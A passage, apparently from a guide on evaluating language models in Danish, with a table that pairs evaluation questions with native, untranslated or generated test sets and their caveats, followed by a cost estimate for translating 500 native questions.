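| Can it answer questions about Denmark? | Native | The score depends on how hard the writers made the questions |
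| Does it understand Danish idiom and wordplay? | Native | There is no English version for comparison |
| Can it find answers in a given set of Danish documents? | Generated from those documents and checked by speakers | The questions may be easier than real ones |

A developer who has a translated test and its English original already has half of the table in the worked example. To fill in the rest, the developer needs a set of native questions and their English translations. At ten cents a word, translating 500 questions of 50 words each costs $2,500.
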